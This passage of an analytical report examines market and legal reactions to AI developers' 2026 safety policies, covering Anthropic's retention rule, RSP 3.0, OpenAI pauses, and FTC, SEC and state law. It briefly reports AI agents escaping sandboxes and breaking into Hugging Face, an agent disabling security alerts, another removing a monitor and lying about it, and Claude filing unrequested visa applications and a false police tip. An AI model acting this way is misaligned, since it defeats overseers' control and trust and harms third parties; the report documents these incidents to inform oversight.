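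## How customers and investors reacted when policies were enforced, loosened or breached

Anthropic warned shareholders in its prospectus that customers might leave over a safety lapse or a delay. By then, customers and investors had reacted to several events. During 2026, Anthropic imposed an unpopular safeguard on corporate customers and dropped its central safety promise, OpenAI paused training twice, and both companies disclosed that their models had acted without permission. Reactions to these events are better evidence than survey answers because customers and investors had money at stake, but they may also reflect changes in prices, rival products and other news at the time.

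### The dispute over stored conversations

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and began storing all of the model's prompts and responses for 30 days. The change affected organisations whose contracts promised zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that nothing changed for consumers, because the company already stored their conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned buyers that the new rule overrode existing agreements. A bank that had negotiated zero retention could either give it up to use Fable 5 or stay on an older model.

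Anthropic wanted the data because some misuse cannot be detected from a single request. An attacker may reword a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through, or spread an attack over several conversations. Aleah Houze of OpenAI gives the example, in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software one day and about remote access another. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details from one session to the next.

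Anthropic expected customers to object to the rule. In an August risk report, which Axios quotes, the company predicted that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same, but called it essential.

Customers objected. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that within a day Microsoft was limiting its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Microsoft also made the model an optional preview in Copilot that a customer's administrator had to switch on. Many businesses declined to use the model, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, refused to expose its private questions to it. A consultant quoted in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) said many companies had an "almost allergic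 reaction". The consultant's firm works closely with Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate the damage.

A few customers approved of the 30-day data retention rule. The security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe praised it in statements that Anthropic published with the rule. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, on Hacker News, reproduces those statements. Three months later, Stripe also welcomed the rule's replacement, because it let Stripe keep the logs in its own cloud account.

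Sales figures are harder to interpret. Ramp, a payments company, tracks AI spending by about 70,000 businesses that use its cards. In July, Fable 5 took 8.0% of their spending on Anthropic's models and the older Opus 4.8 took 28.0%, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) put Fable's share at 11% in late August and reported that it had stopped growing. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in July, so Fable 5 would have been bringing in about $7 billion a year if its share was also 11% among all customers.

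Willison and Fortune both blame the price. Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sent and $50 per million that the model produced. Ramp's figures probably understate the effect of retention, because most of its 70,000 businesses must be too small to have negotiated zero retention. Anthropic's filters also sent some harmless-looking test prompts to a weaker model, and the company temporarily withdrew its latest models, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

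Aaron Levie, chief executive of the document storage company Box, did blame retention for slowing adoption of Fable. He told investors in August that customers needed special exceptions to use it, according to Constellation Research's *Box CEO Levie says model prices falling, excited about open weight options*. He guessed that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue". Levie sees the orders of many large companies, though he also sells a platform that lets them switch between developers.

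### How the rule changed

OpenAI used the dispute to compete. On 19 August, it promised to keep zero data retention for eligible business customers and previewed a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). The next day Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. Anthropic confirmed this and announced the details on 1 September.

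Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores conversations in the customer's own cloud account, where Anthropic's software scans them for patterns of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), more than 100 customers helped design it, including a quarter of the hundred largest American companies by revenue and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The banks objected to the June rule because they must notify clients, amend contracts and satisfy internal auditors each time a new company holds their data, and because some laws restrict who may read it.

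| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where conversations are stored | With Anthropic | In the customer's cloud account | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys |
| Who investigates an alert | Reviewers approved by Anthropic | The customer's staff | The customer's staff; OpenAI decides on enforcement |
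| What the developer's staff can read | Flagged conversations | No conversations | Type and severity of the alert |
| Who pays for storage | Anthropic | The customer | The customer, if it stores the data |

Customers can therefore change a safeguard when they dislike it enough, though they did not necessarily make it weaker. A bank's security team is well placed to respond when a thief uses the bank's stolen login details or the bank's own AI agent breaks into a database. The design is worse at catching a customer who is the attacker, because that customer receives the alert. Such a customer is unlikely to be a large bank, and Anthropic still screens each request as it arrives.

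Anthropic did loosen its policy during the transition. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention, so Anthropic gave up monitoring across their conversations. It had called that monitoring essential only weeks earlier. When the new system reached public testing in late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed the temporary exemption, alongside the 30-day rule for everyone else.

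Neither company has fully explained its design. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that a developer's software has to decrypt conversations to scan them, even if no employee can read them. OpenAI also reserves the right in its technical documentation to make a model ineligible for zero retention.

A buyer's decision clearly depended on the content of this safeguard, so the rule meets the test for assurance better than most of what corporate buyers ask about. However, the incentive was against having the safeguard, and OpenAI's decision not to follow suit strengthened that incentive, as Anthropic had foreseen.

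### Restricted models and paused training

Customers tolerated a restricted release more easily. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their software through its Project Glasswing programme. In late November, the versions sold under the Mythos name were still available only to approved partners. Anthropic's revenue kept growing, but the growth came from other models, so the restriction is unlikely to have caused it.

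Customers had less to complain about with the restricted release than with the retention rule, because the restriction took away nothing they already had, while the retention rule changed terms on which some of them had built their compliance procedures. Withholding a model may also advertise it, since a model too dangerous for general sale is presumably very capable. FIS, which supplies technology to banks, mentioned its work with Project Glasswing when it endorsed Anthropic's new monitoring system. Buyers cannot easily tell how much a company gives up by restricting a release and how much it gains in publicity.

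OpenAI's pauses affected customers even less directly. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of new models. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. 张 reports that OpenAI used a pause to strengthen its training environment and network controls.

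A training pause like this would not by itself cut off business customers, because they use finished models, which OpenAI can keep running. Reports that a pause interrupted their service are therefore doubtful unless they identify a product that OpenAI also switched off. Anthropic's temporary withdrawal of its latest models is a better example of lost service, because a company that had built a product on Fable 5 would have had to replace the model. Companies waiting for OpenAI's next model only had to wait a little longer.

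Investors seemed more worried by the prospect of longer delays. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that listing the company's shares in 2026 would be unwise given concerns about AI safety. According to 张, a contract that lets traders bet on OpenAI's value then fell by about 7% at one point in the day. The contract trades on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency platform, and gives holders no shares in OpenAI. Its price may have fallen because traders thought OpenAI would earn less, or because investors would have to wait longer to sell.

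Dario Amodei published an essay on regulation the same day, and over that weekend Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX endorsed a possible pause in AI development. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that global markets dipped on the Monday as investors considered how a slowdown would affect economic growth. The technology investor Gavin Baker, however, thought Amodei's proposals were sincere but "would be good for his business over the long-term". Investors who agree with him could welcome a call for caution if they expect it to hold back Anthropic's competitors.

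### What RSP 3.0 changed

Anthropic loosened the RSP on 24 February 2026. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had promised that, whatever competitors did, it would not train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought every leading developer should do.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
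| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of safeguards | Each threshold triggers a defined safety level | Developer makes a "strong argument" that risk is low |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Hacking ability | Under continuing assessment | No threshold |
| AI that dramatically speeds up AI research | At minimum, security against theft by states | Ambitious security research, full logging and alignment checks; stronger security recommended for the industry |
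| Public reporting | Key material on tests and releases | Risk Report every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals |

The row on AI research became relevant in November, when Anthropic met the threshold for accelerated research. The two versions define the threshold differently, but under the 2025 policy a comparable finding would have required security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing the model. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had promised ambitious research into such security but did not have to achieve that level of security first.

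Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which no party can get the result they all want by acting alone. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It also promised to follow the stricter recommendations in some circumstances, such as when it was confident that its main competitors were doing the same.

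The argument has merit, because a pause by one developer would protect the public much less than a pause by all. The old promise was also less complete than it looked, because version 2.2 committed Anthropic to higher safety levels but left their details for a future update.

But the change also removed the main way outsiders could catch Anthropic breaking its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the safety levels were useful because they constrained the company, or at least forced it to admit breaking a promise. Anthropic now promises a strong argument and judges that argument's strength itself. Mowshowitz also notes that the conditional promises leave out the most likely case, in which a close competitor has weaker protections. He reports that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic is more favourable and thinks the new policy still pushes staff to improve safeguards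 and helps the industry agree on the risks. A Risk Report that cannot block a release may also be more candid, since nobody gains by softening its findings.

OpenAI had already included an exception in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's change because it takes effect only after a rival has released such a system, but it still makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on the least careful of its serious competitors.

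SoftBank agreed to its large investment in OpenAI two weeks before the clause appeared, so the deal is not evidence of how investors felt about the clause.

### Money before and after the change

Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round at a $380 billion valuation on 12 February, twelve days before its new Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. At the end of May, it raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation. Any investor in the second round who read the policy knew that the old promise was no longer in it.

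Anthropic's value had risen two and a half times, but its revenue had risen even faster. In February investors valued the company at about 27 times its annualised revenue of $14 billion (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts the May valuation at 20.5 times the $47 billion that Anthropic reported that month. The lower multiple was probably not a penalty for the RSP, because investors usually pay less per dollar of sales as a company grows and has less room to multiply in size. A small penalty or reward could still be hidden in either figure.

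Anthropic also kept gaining new customers. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026), published three weeks after the change, cites Ramp data showing that Anthropic received more than 73% of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time. Ten weeks earlier it had split that spending evenly with OpenAI, and in early December OpenAI had led by 60 to 40. Anthropic's share was therefore rising well before the RSP changed, and the change did not visibly interrupt that rise.

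Customers' reactions to version 3.0 of the RSP are also hard to isolate because it took effect on the day that Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use. Some customers might have signed up that week because they admired Anthropic for defying the Pentagon, without hearing about the RSP. Others might have left because of the Pentagon dispute, and sales figures would not distinguish them from customers who left because of the RSP.

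No large customer or investor is known to have publicly objected to the change. The critics Mowshowitz quotes are mostly AI researchers and commentators. He says many people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions, and one critic he quotes was particularly concerned about people who had encouraged talented researchers to join Anthropic. Staff who joined because of the RSP may have had more at stake in its wording than most customers.

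Silence is weak evidence of indifference, since a company can leave without explaining why and an investor can decline a deal in private. Even so, customers responded very differently to data retention. When Anthropic stored conversations for 30 days, they complained, switched the model off and helped to design a replacement. They apparently stayed when it withdrew an unconditional promise about catastrophe, which changed neither the product nor the contract. This is roughly what one would expect if customers pay mainly to avoid their own losses.

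### Reactions to failures

On 14 August, Anthropic disclosed in a report that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic promises to maintain these filters, among other protections, regardless of what its competitors do. Most press coverage led with another of the report's findings, about the risk from misaligned models. Customers were still arguing over data retention that month, but no comparable protest over the filters became public.

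The contractors worked for Anthropic, so the lapse did not expose customers' data. It might still have been dangerous if a contractor had wanted to make a weapon.

Unintended actions by models are closer to what customers fear. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 9 October, 张 reports, it disclosed that Claude had submitted several visa applications to the US State Department and a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police without instructions. A company that lets Claude use its email could easily imagine Claude doing something similar in its name.

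OpenAI made similar disclosures. In September it reported that agents in training had escaped their restricted environment and reached outside systems, including government and university websites, and it notified more than 100 institutions. On 20 October it disclosed that an agent working on an internal task had switched off automatic alerts to the security team. In another incident, an agent removed a monitoring system and denied doing so when an employee asked.

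Forlini reports that such incidents made companies more afraid of losing control of their data and more interested in open models, which a company can run on its own equipment. That interest also had other causes, such as suspicion that developers learn from their customers' work. Running an open model takes more expertise and may mean giving up the best performance, so a company that talks about switching may not do it. Open models would not necessarily behave better, but a company that runs its own can limit what the model can access.

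Anthropic still attracted investors after the October disclosure, and six weeks later it sold its shares for more than the top of its original price range. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so there was no ordinary share price to show how investors reacted.

On Friday 18 September, users found that ZCode, a programming tool from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had been encrypting the files in their workspaces and uploading them to the cloud. The uploads were initially on by default, and the decryption key was also held in the cloud. Zhipu apologised and fixed the problem, but its shares fell by more than 16% over the next three trading days.

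张 lists other reasons for the fall, including a change to Zhipu's financing plans and a general decline in AI shares. The shares lost 46.36% over September, so most of the month's loss came on other days. Even if investors were reacting to ZCode, the fault concerned customers' private files, so their reaction would be weak evidence of how they value precautions against catastrophe.

### Separating safety news from other news

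Financial economists use event studies to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else that moves a share price. They first estimate how the share normally moves with the market, then subtract that normal movement from what happened after the news:

$$AR_t = R_t - (\alpha + \beta R_{m,t})$$

*R<sub>t</sub>* is the share's return on day *t*, and *R<sub>m,t</sub>* is the market's return that day. *α* is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and *β* measures how strongly the share follows the market. The remainder, *AR<sub>t</sub>*, is the abnormal return. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over the few days around the news and check whether the total is larger than the share's ordinary fluctuations.

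A very rough estimate is possible for Zhipu. If its shares fell 16% in those three days and 46.36% in the month, they fell about 36% over the other 19 or so trading days, an average of 2.3% a day. At that rate, they would have fallen about 7% in the three days anyway, which leaves about 9 percentage points that ZCode might explain.

Even those 9 points could be chance. Suppose Zhipu's shares typically moved 5% a day after allowing for the market. Over three days, the typical movement would be 5% multiplied by the square root of 3, or about 8.7%. Statisticians would normally want a fall of twice that, about 17%, before ruling out ordinary fluctuation. And if Zhipu changed its financing plans during the same three days, the share price alone could not show how much each piece of news moved the shares.

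A convincing study of investors' reactions would need the exact time the news became public, a heavily traded share, and a few days without other important announcements. The news would also have to surprise investors, because the price may already reflect a policy change they expect. RSP 3.0 doesn't meet these conditions because Anthropic had no listed shares in February and the Pentagon dispute broke out in the same week. Alphabet's shares trade heavily, but Google DeepMind's safety framework is a small matter for a company with such large advertising and cloud businesses.

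Studying several similar events would help, because chance share-price movements tend to cancel out in an average. Researchers could, for example, compare every case in which a listed developer admitted that a model had acted without permission. They would have to treat pauses separately from failures, because a pause can reduce both a company's sales and its chance of a disaster, and the share price reflects only the combined effect. To estimate how much investors value the safety benefit, researchers could compare a pause for safety with an engineering delay of the same length.

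The retention dispute offers a better test of how customers react than any share price. Anthropic's June rule changed the terms for customers with zero retention but not for other business customers, and both groups faced the same prices. Researchers could compare how quickly each group adopted Fable 5, adjusting for how quickly it had adopted earlier models. If the customers with zero retention fell behind in June and caught up after the September exemption, the likely reason would be retention rather than price. Anthropic has the billing records to make this comparison and could use it to estimate how much revenue the safeguard cost.

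## Legal penalties for misleading safety claims

Until the end of 2025, an American AI developer could often violate its own safety framework without breaking the law. Courts do not enforce a statement of plans merely because a company published it. The developer risked a penalty mainly if it had misled customers or investors, or had promised in a contract to follow the framework. Those risks remain, and since January 2026 California has also required the largest developers to follow their frameworks and tell the truth about them.

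### Deceiving customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. A developer that advertised "our model resists all known jailbreaks" without testing it could break the law even if the claim turned out to be true.

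Companies may praise their products in terms so vague that no sensible buyer would rely on them, which lawyers call puffery. For example, a café can call its coffee the best in the world without proof, but it needs evidence to call it organic.

Privacy policies are the closest precedent for safety frameworks. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has treated breaking a privacy policy as deceiving customers. It could apply the same reasoning to a safety framework, though customers have a more obvious interest in their own data than in a developer's tests of whether its models could help build weapons. The FTC also protects customers that are organisations. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners, of exaggerating how well the scanners distinguish weapons from harmless objects. Evolv settled and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

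A first offence often costs a company little, because the FTC usually starts by obtaining an order that requires it to stop. The FTC can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. State attorneys general enforce similar laws, and many can seek penalties for a first offence.

### Misleading investors

The US Supreme Court treats a fact as material to investors if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts weigh its probability against its size. A 0.1% chance of a disaster that would destroy a company worth $1.3 trillion would cost shareholders $1.3 billion on average, so even an unlikely catastrophe could be material.

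This test, like the one for assurance, depends on whether information would change a decision. The law is therefore weaker when investors pay no attention to safety frameworks, because a developer accused of lying about one can argue that the lie was not material.

The law is strictest when a company registers shares for sale to the public. Buyers can sue over a material false statement in the registration statement without proving that the company knew it was false. They can generally recover any fall in the shares' value below the price they paid, unless the company proves that something else caused it. Suppose a developer sells 1 billion shares at $80 after falsely claiming in its registration statement that it tests every model for weapons risks. If the truth comes out and the price falls to $60, buyers could claim up to $20 billion.

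Interviews, system cards and pitches to private investors fall under a more general rule against fraud. An investor who sues under that rule has to prove that the company misled investors deliberately or recklessly. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that silence does not break this rule but half-truths do. A developer that publishes no test results therefore faces less legal risk under the rule than one that publishes the good results and hides the bad ones.

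Opinions can also mislead. The Supreme Court reasoned in 2015 that a company that sincerely said it believed it was obeying the law might still mislead investors if the company had never consulted a lawyer. By the same logic, a developer that wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" could mislead investors if nobody had tested the safeguards.

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as plans and forecasts. Investors cannot win a lawsuit over such a statement if the company identified it as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings, or if they cannot prove that the company knew it was false. The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not use it for its prospectus. It would have to rely on the courts' older and less certain reluctance to punish companies for forecasts that come with specific warnings. Now that Anthropic's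 shares are listed, the safe harbour can cover plans in its quarterly reports. It applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case.

### Promises in a contract

A customer can sue more easily over a safety promise in its own contract, because the customer does not have to prove that the developer lied. A developer that sincerely promised to test every model and then ran out of time has still broken the contract. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms of 2025 did not include their safety frameworks, and business contracts often exclude any promise made elsewhere, so a customer would first have to negotiate the relevant commitments into its contract.

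Courts normally award what the customer lost. If a developer skips a promised test and nothing goes wrong, a hospital that uses the model may have no measurable loss. A right to cancel or to receive a fixed payment for each missed test would be worth more to the hospital than a general right to sue.

The US government has a stronger remedy under the False Claims Act. A supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The falsehood must be material to the decision to pay, so an agency that wants this protection for a safety framework should make compliance a condition of payment and act on violations.

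### Why precise claims carry more risk

A developer might put any of these three invented sentences on its website:

| Claim | Customers and regulators | Investors | If it appears in a contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "We put safety first" | Usually puffery | Usually puffery | Probably too vague to enforce |
| "We intend to test every model" | Deceptive if the company had no such plan | Safe harbour may protect a listed company, but not in a first share offering | Weak, because "intend" promises little |
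| "An outside reviewer approved this model" | Deceptive if no such approval took place | No safe harbour, because it describes the past | Grounds for a claim if untrue |

"We put safety first" is hard to disprove because nobody can say exactly what the company would have done otherwise, but such general claims can still be legally risky in some contexts. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing called the aircraft "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC alleged that Boeing already knew the plane's flight control system posed a safety problem, and Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle. An AI developer that publicly claimed to put safety first while hiding a specific danger might not be able to defend the claim as puffery.

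A company that publishes the sentence "We intend to test every model" is describing its plans on that day. If it really has such a plan and drops it a year later, the statement was true when published, but leaving it on the website would mislead people. An investor who sued would need internal emails or witnesses to show what the company had planned. A customer could more easily enforce "We will test every model" in a contract, because they would only have to find one untested model.

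The claim "An outside reviewer approved this model" would be false if the reviewer belonged to the same company, examined an earlier version or declined to approve anything. It can also mislead when every word is true, for example if the reviewer spent one afternoon on the model and checked only its spelling. Each added detail, such as the reviewer's name or the number of hours, gives customers more information and a court another fact to check.

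### What misleading claims have cost

The SEC has brought several cases over exaggerated claims about AI. Penalties have been much larger when a company misled investors about physical safety and people had died.

| Company | What the SEC alleged | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delphia, 2024 | Investment adviser said its AI used clients' data to choose investments, when it did not | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | Investment adviser falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser | $175,000 |
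| Presto Automation, 2025 | Company said its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders, when most orders needed human help | None, partly because of its finances |
| Boeing, 2022 | Misleading reassurance about the 737 MAX after fatal crashes | $200 million |
| Vale, 2023 | Mining company misled investors about a dam that collapsed and killed 270 people | $55.9 million |

The SEC also sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, in April 2025. It alleged that the founder had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors did the work by hand. Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day. Nate was a private company, so securities law applies to developers even if their shares are not publicly traded.

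None of these cases concerned a safety framework. In the AI cases, the companies described technology that they did not have or that did not work as they said, which is easier to prove than that a test for biological weapons risks was weak. The Vale case is a closer comparison, because the SEC alleged that the company had manipulated safety audits and then reassured investors in its sustainability reports. An AI developer could face the same kind of claim over its annual safety report.

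### The FTC inquiry and the states' lawsuits

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The marketing documents would let it compare what each company told customers with what its staff knew.

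On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Curi (2026) also reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The FTC can subpoena a company without accusing it of wrongdoing, and politics may have influenced this investigation. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and the administration was still fighting Anthropic in court. Curi thinks the focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's prediction that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. A customer should therefore wait for the FTC's findings before concluding that either company misled anyone.

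The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June under the state's deceptive trade practices law, accusing it of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that at least eight states have sued over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults. These cases concern harm to ChatGPT's users and the people around them, which consumer law covers more readily than catastrophic harm.

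California's lawsuit of 16 November against OpenAI relates more closely to safety frameworks. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during such tests but failed to follow its internal policies. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them. According to Boone, OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened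 its safeguards.

On the title page, Bonta cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not its AI safety law. The unfair competition law lets prosecutors act against claims likely to deceive the public and seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private groups can sue under the same law but cannot obtain penalties. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four campaign groups ask for a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

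### California's SB 53

California enacted its AI safety law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Such a developer must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and comply with it;
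- explain in the framework how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects model weights;
- publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
- summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. That defence covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its framework can owe a penalty even if it never lied about it.

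The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith defence. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law does not define how to count violations, so a long breach might cost several million dollars, but the fine alone would still add very little to what a company loses by being caught.

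SB 53 may do more to increase the chance that developers are caught. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These employees are often the only people who know that a test was skipped or weakened. But customers will seldom see the reports, because the law exempts such reports from public records requests.

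The best-known allegation under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for hacking ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required extra safeguards, which OpenAI had not put in place, against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety work. OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not. It conceded that the wording of its safety framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

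California's attorney general would not say whether he was investigating, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. The dispute shows how unclear wording in a developer's own promises can protect it. A court would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised.

SB 53 also doesn't cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Under the law, a critical safety incident must involve death, injury or at least $1 billion in damage, with one narrow exception for models that deceive their developers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the failure to cover the attack a mistake.

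The federal government could still override SB 53. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By its own terms, SB 53 gives way to federal law and to conflicting federal contracts. No court is known to have blocked it, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify* (2026), were still advising California in November on how to implement it.

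### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York passed a similar law in December 2025. From January 2027, large developers there must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Developers that make false statements or fail to report can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Illinois has also adopted rules on frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with the other two states' laws.

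The European Union's penalties are much larger. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned its third-quarter revenue in every quarter of a year, 3% would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also impose such a fine on a developer that gives it misleading information.

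Developers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office, along with a report on each of their most capable models. They do not have to publish all of this, so European customers may learn less than the regulator does.

### When every large supplier has a framework

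Publishing a safety framework was a weak signal even when it was voluntary. California now requires large developers to publish one, so doing so shows only that they obey that requirement. A smaller developer that publishes one voluntarily still stands out a little.

Under the requirement, buyers can compare frameworks more easily because they can expect them to cover the same subjects. They can also look up a developer's justification for any material change, and they have somewhat more reason to believe a claim of compliance because a false one is now illegal. But the law lets each developer choose its own thresholds. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that SB 53 requires little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicating honestly about it. A developer can therefore still distinguish itself, but only by promising more than the others or by proving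 that it kept its promises.

### Whether liability makes promises truer or vaguer

Legal risk can separate careful suppliers from careless ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a vague safety claim earns a supplier 4 with no legal risk, while a precise claim earns 6 but can lead to a penalty if it proves wrong. The chance of paying that penalty is 5% for a careful supplier and 30% for a careless one.

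| Penalty | Careful supplier's precise claim | Careless supplier's precise claim | Who does better with a precise claim than a vague one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5.75 | 4.5 | Both |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | Only the careful supplier |
| 60 | 3 | −12 | Neither |

At a penalty of 20, a precise claim is evidence that a supplier is careful, because a careless supplier cannot afford the risk of making one. At 60, the careful supplier also makes only vague claims, because it could be penalised for an honest mistake. California's good-faith defence reduces that risk for the careful supplier without protecting one that lies.

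The result depends on buyers paying more for precise claims. If precise and vague claims both earned 4, any penalty, however small, would make the vague claim the better choice for every supplier. Corporate buyers have shown little sign of paying more for precise claims about catastrophic risk, so liability on that subject is more likely to produce cautious wording than better tests.

Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish a framework and summarise their risk assessments. They can still say less in interviews and advertisements, and write the required documents so that they commit to very little.

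Legislators can counter vague safety policies by requiring developers to be precise as well as to publish. Signatories to the EU code, for example, have to define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. A developer that must name such a threshold cannot avoid liability by writing that it takes the danger seriously, though it can still set the threshold high.

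## Outside audits and insurance as evidence for buyers

A court can punish a false safety claim only after someone discovers that it is false. Customers and investors can seldom tell, because only a developer's staff can see whether it kept its promises. Outside reviewers have begun to work inside Anthropic and test OpenAI's internal systems, and insurers have begun to price some of the harm that AI does. Both could give buyers evidence that doesn't come from the developer.

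### What a framework leaves out

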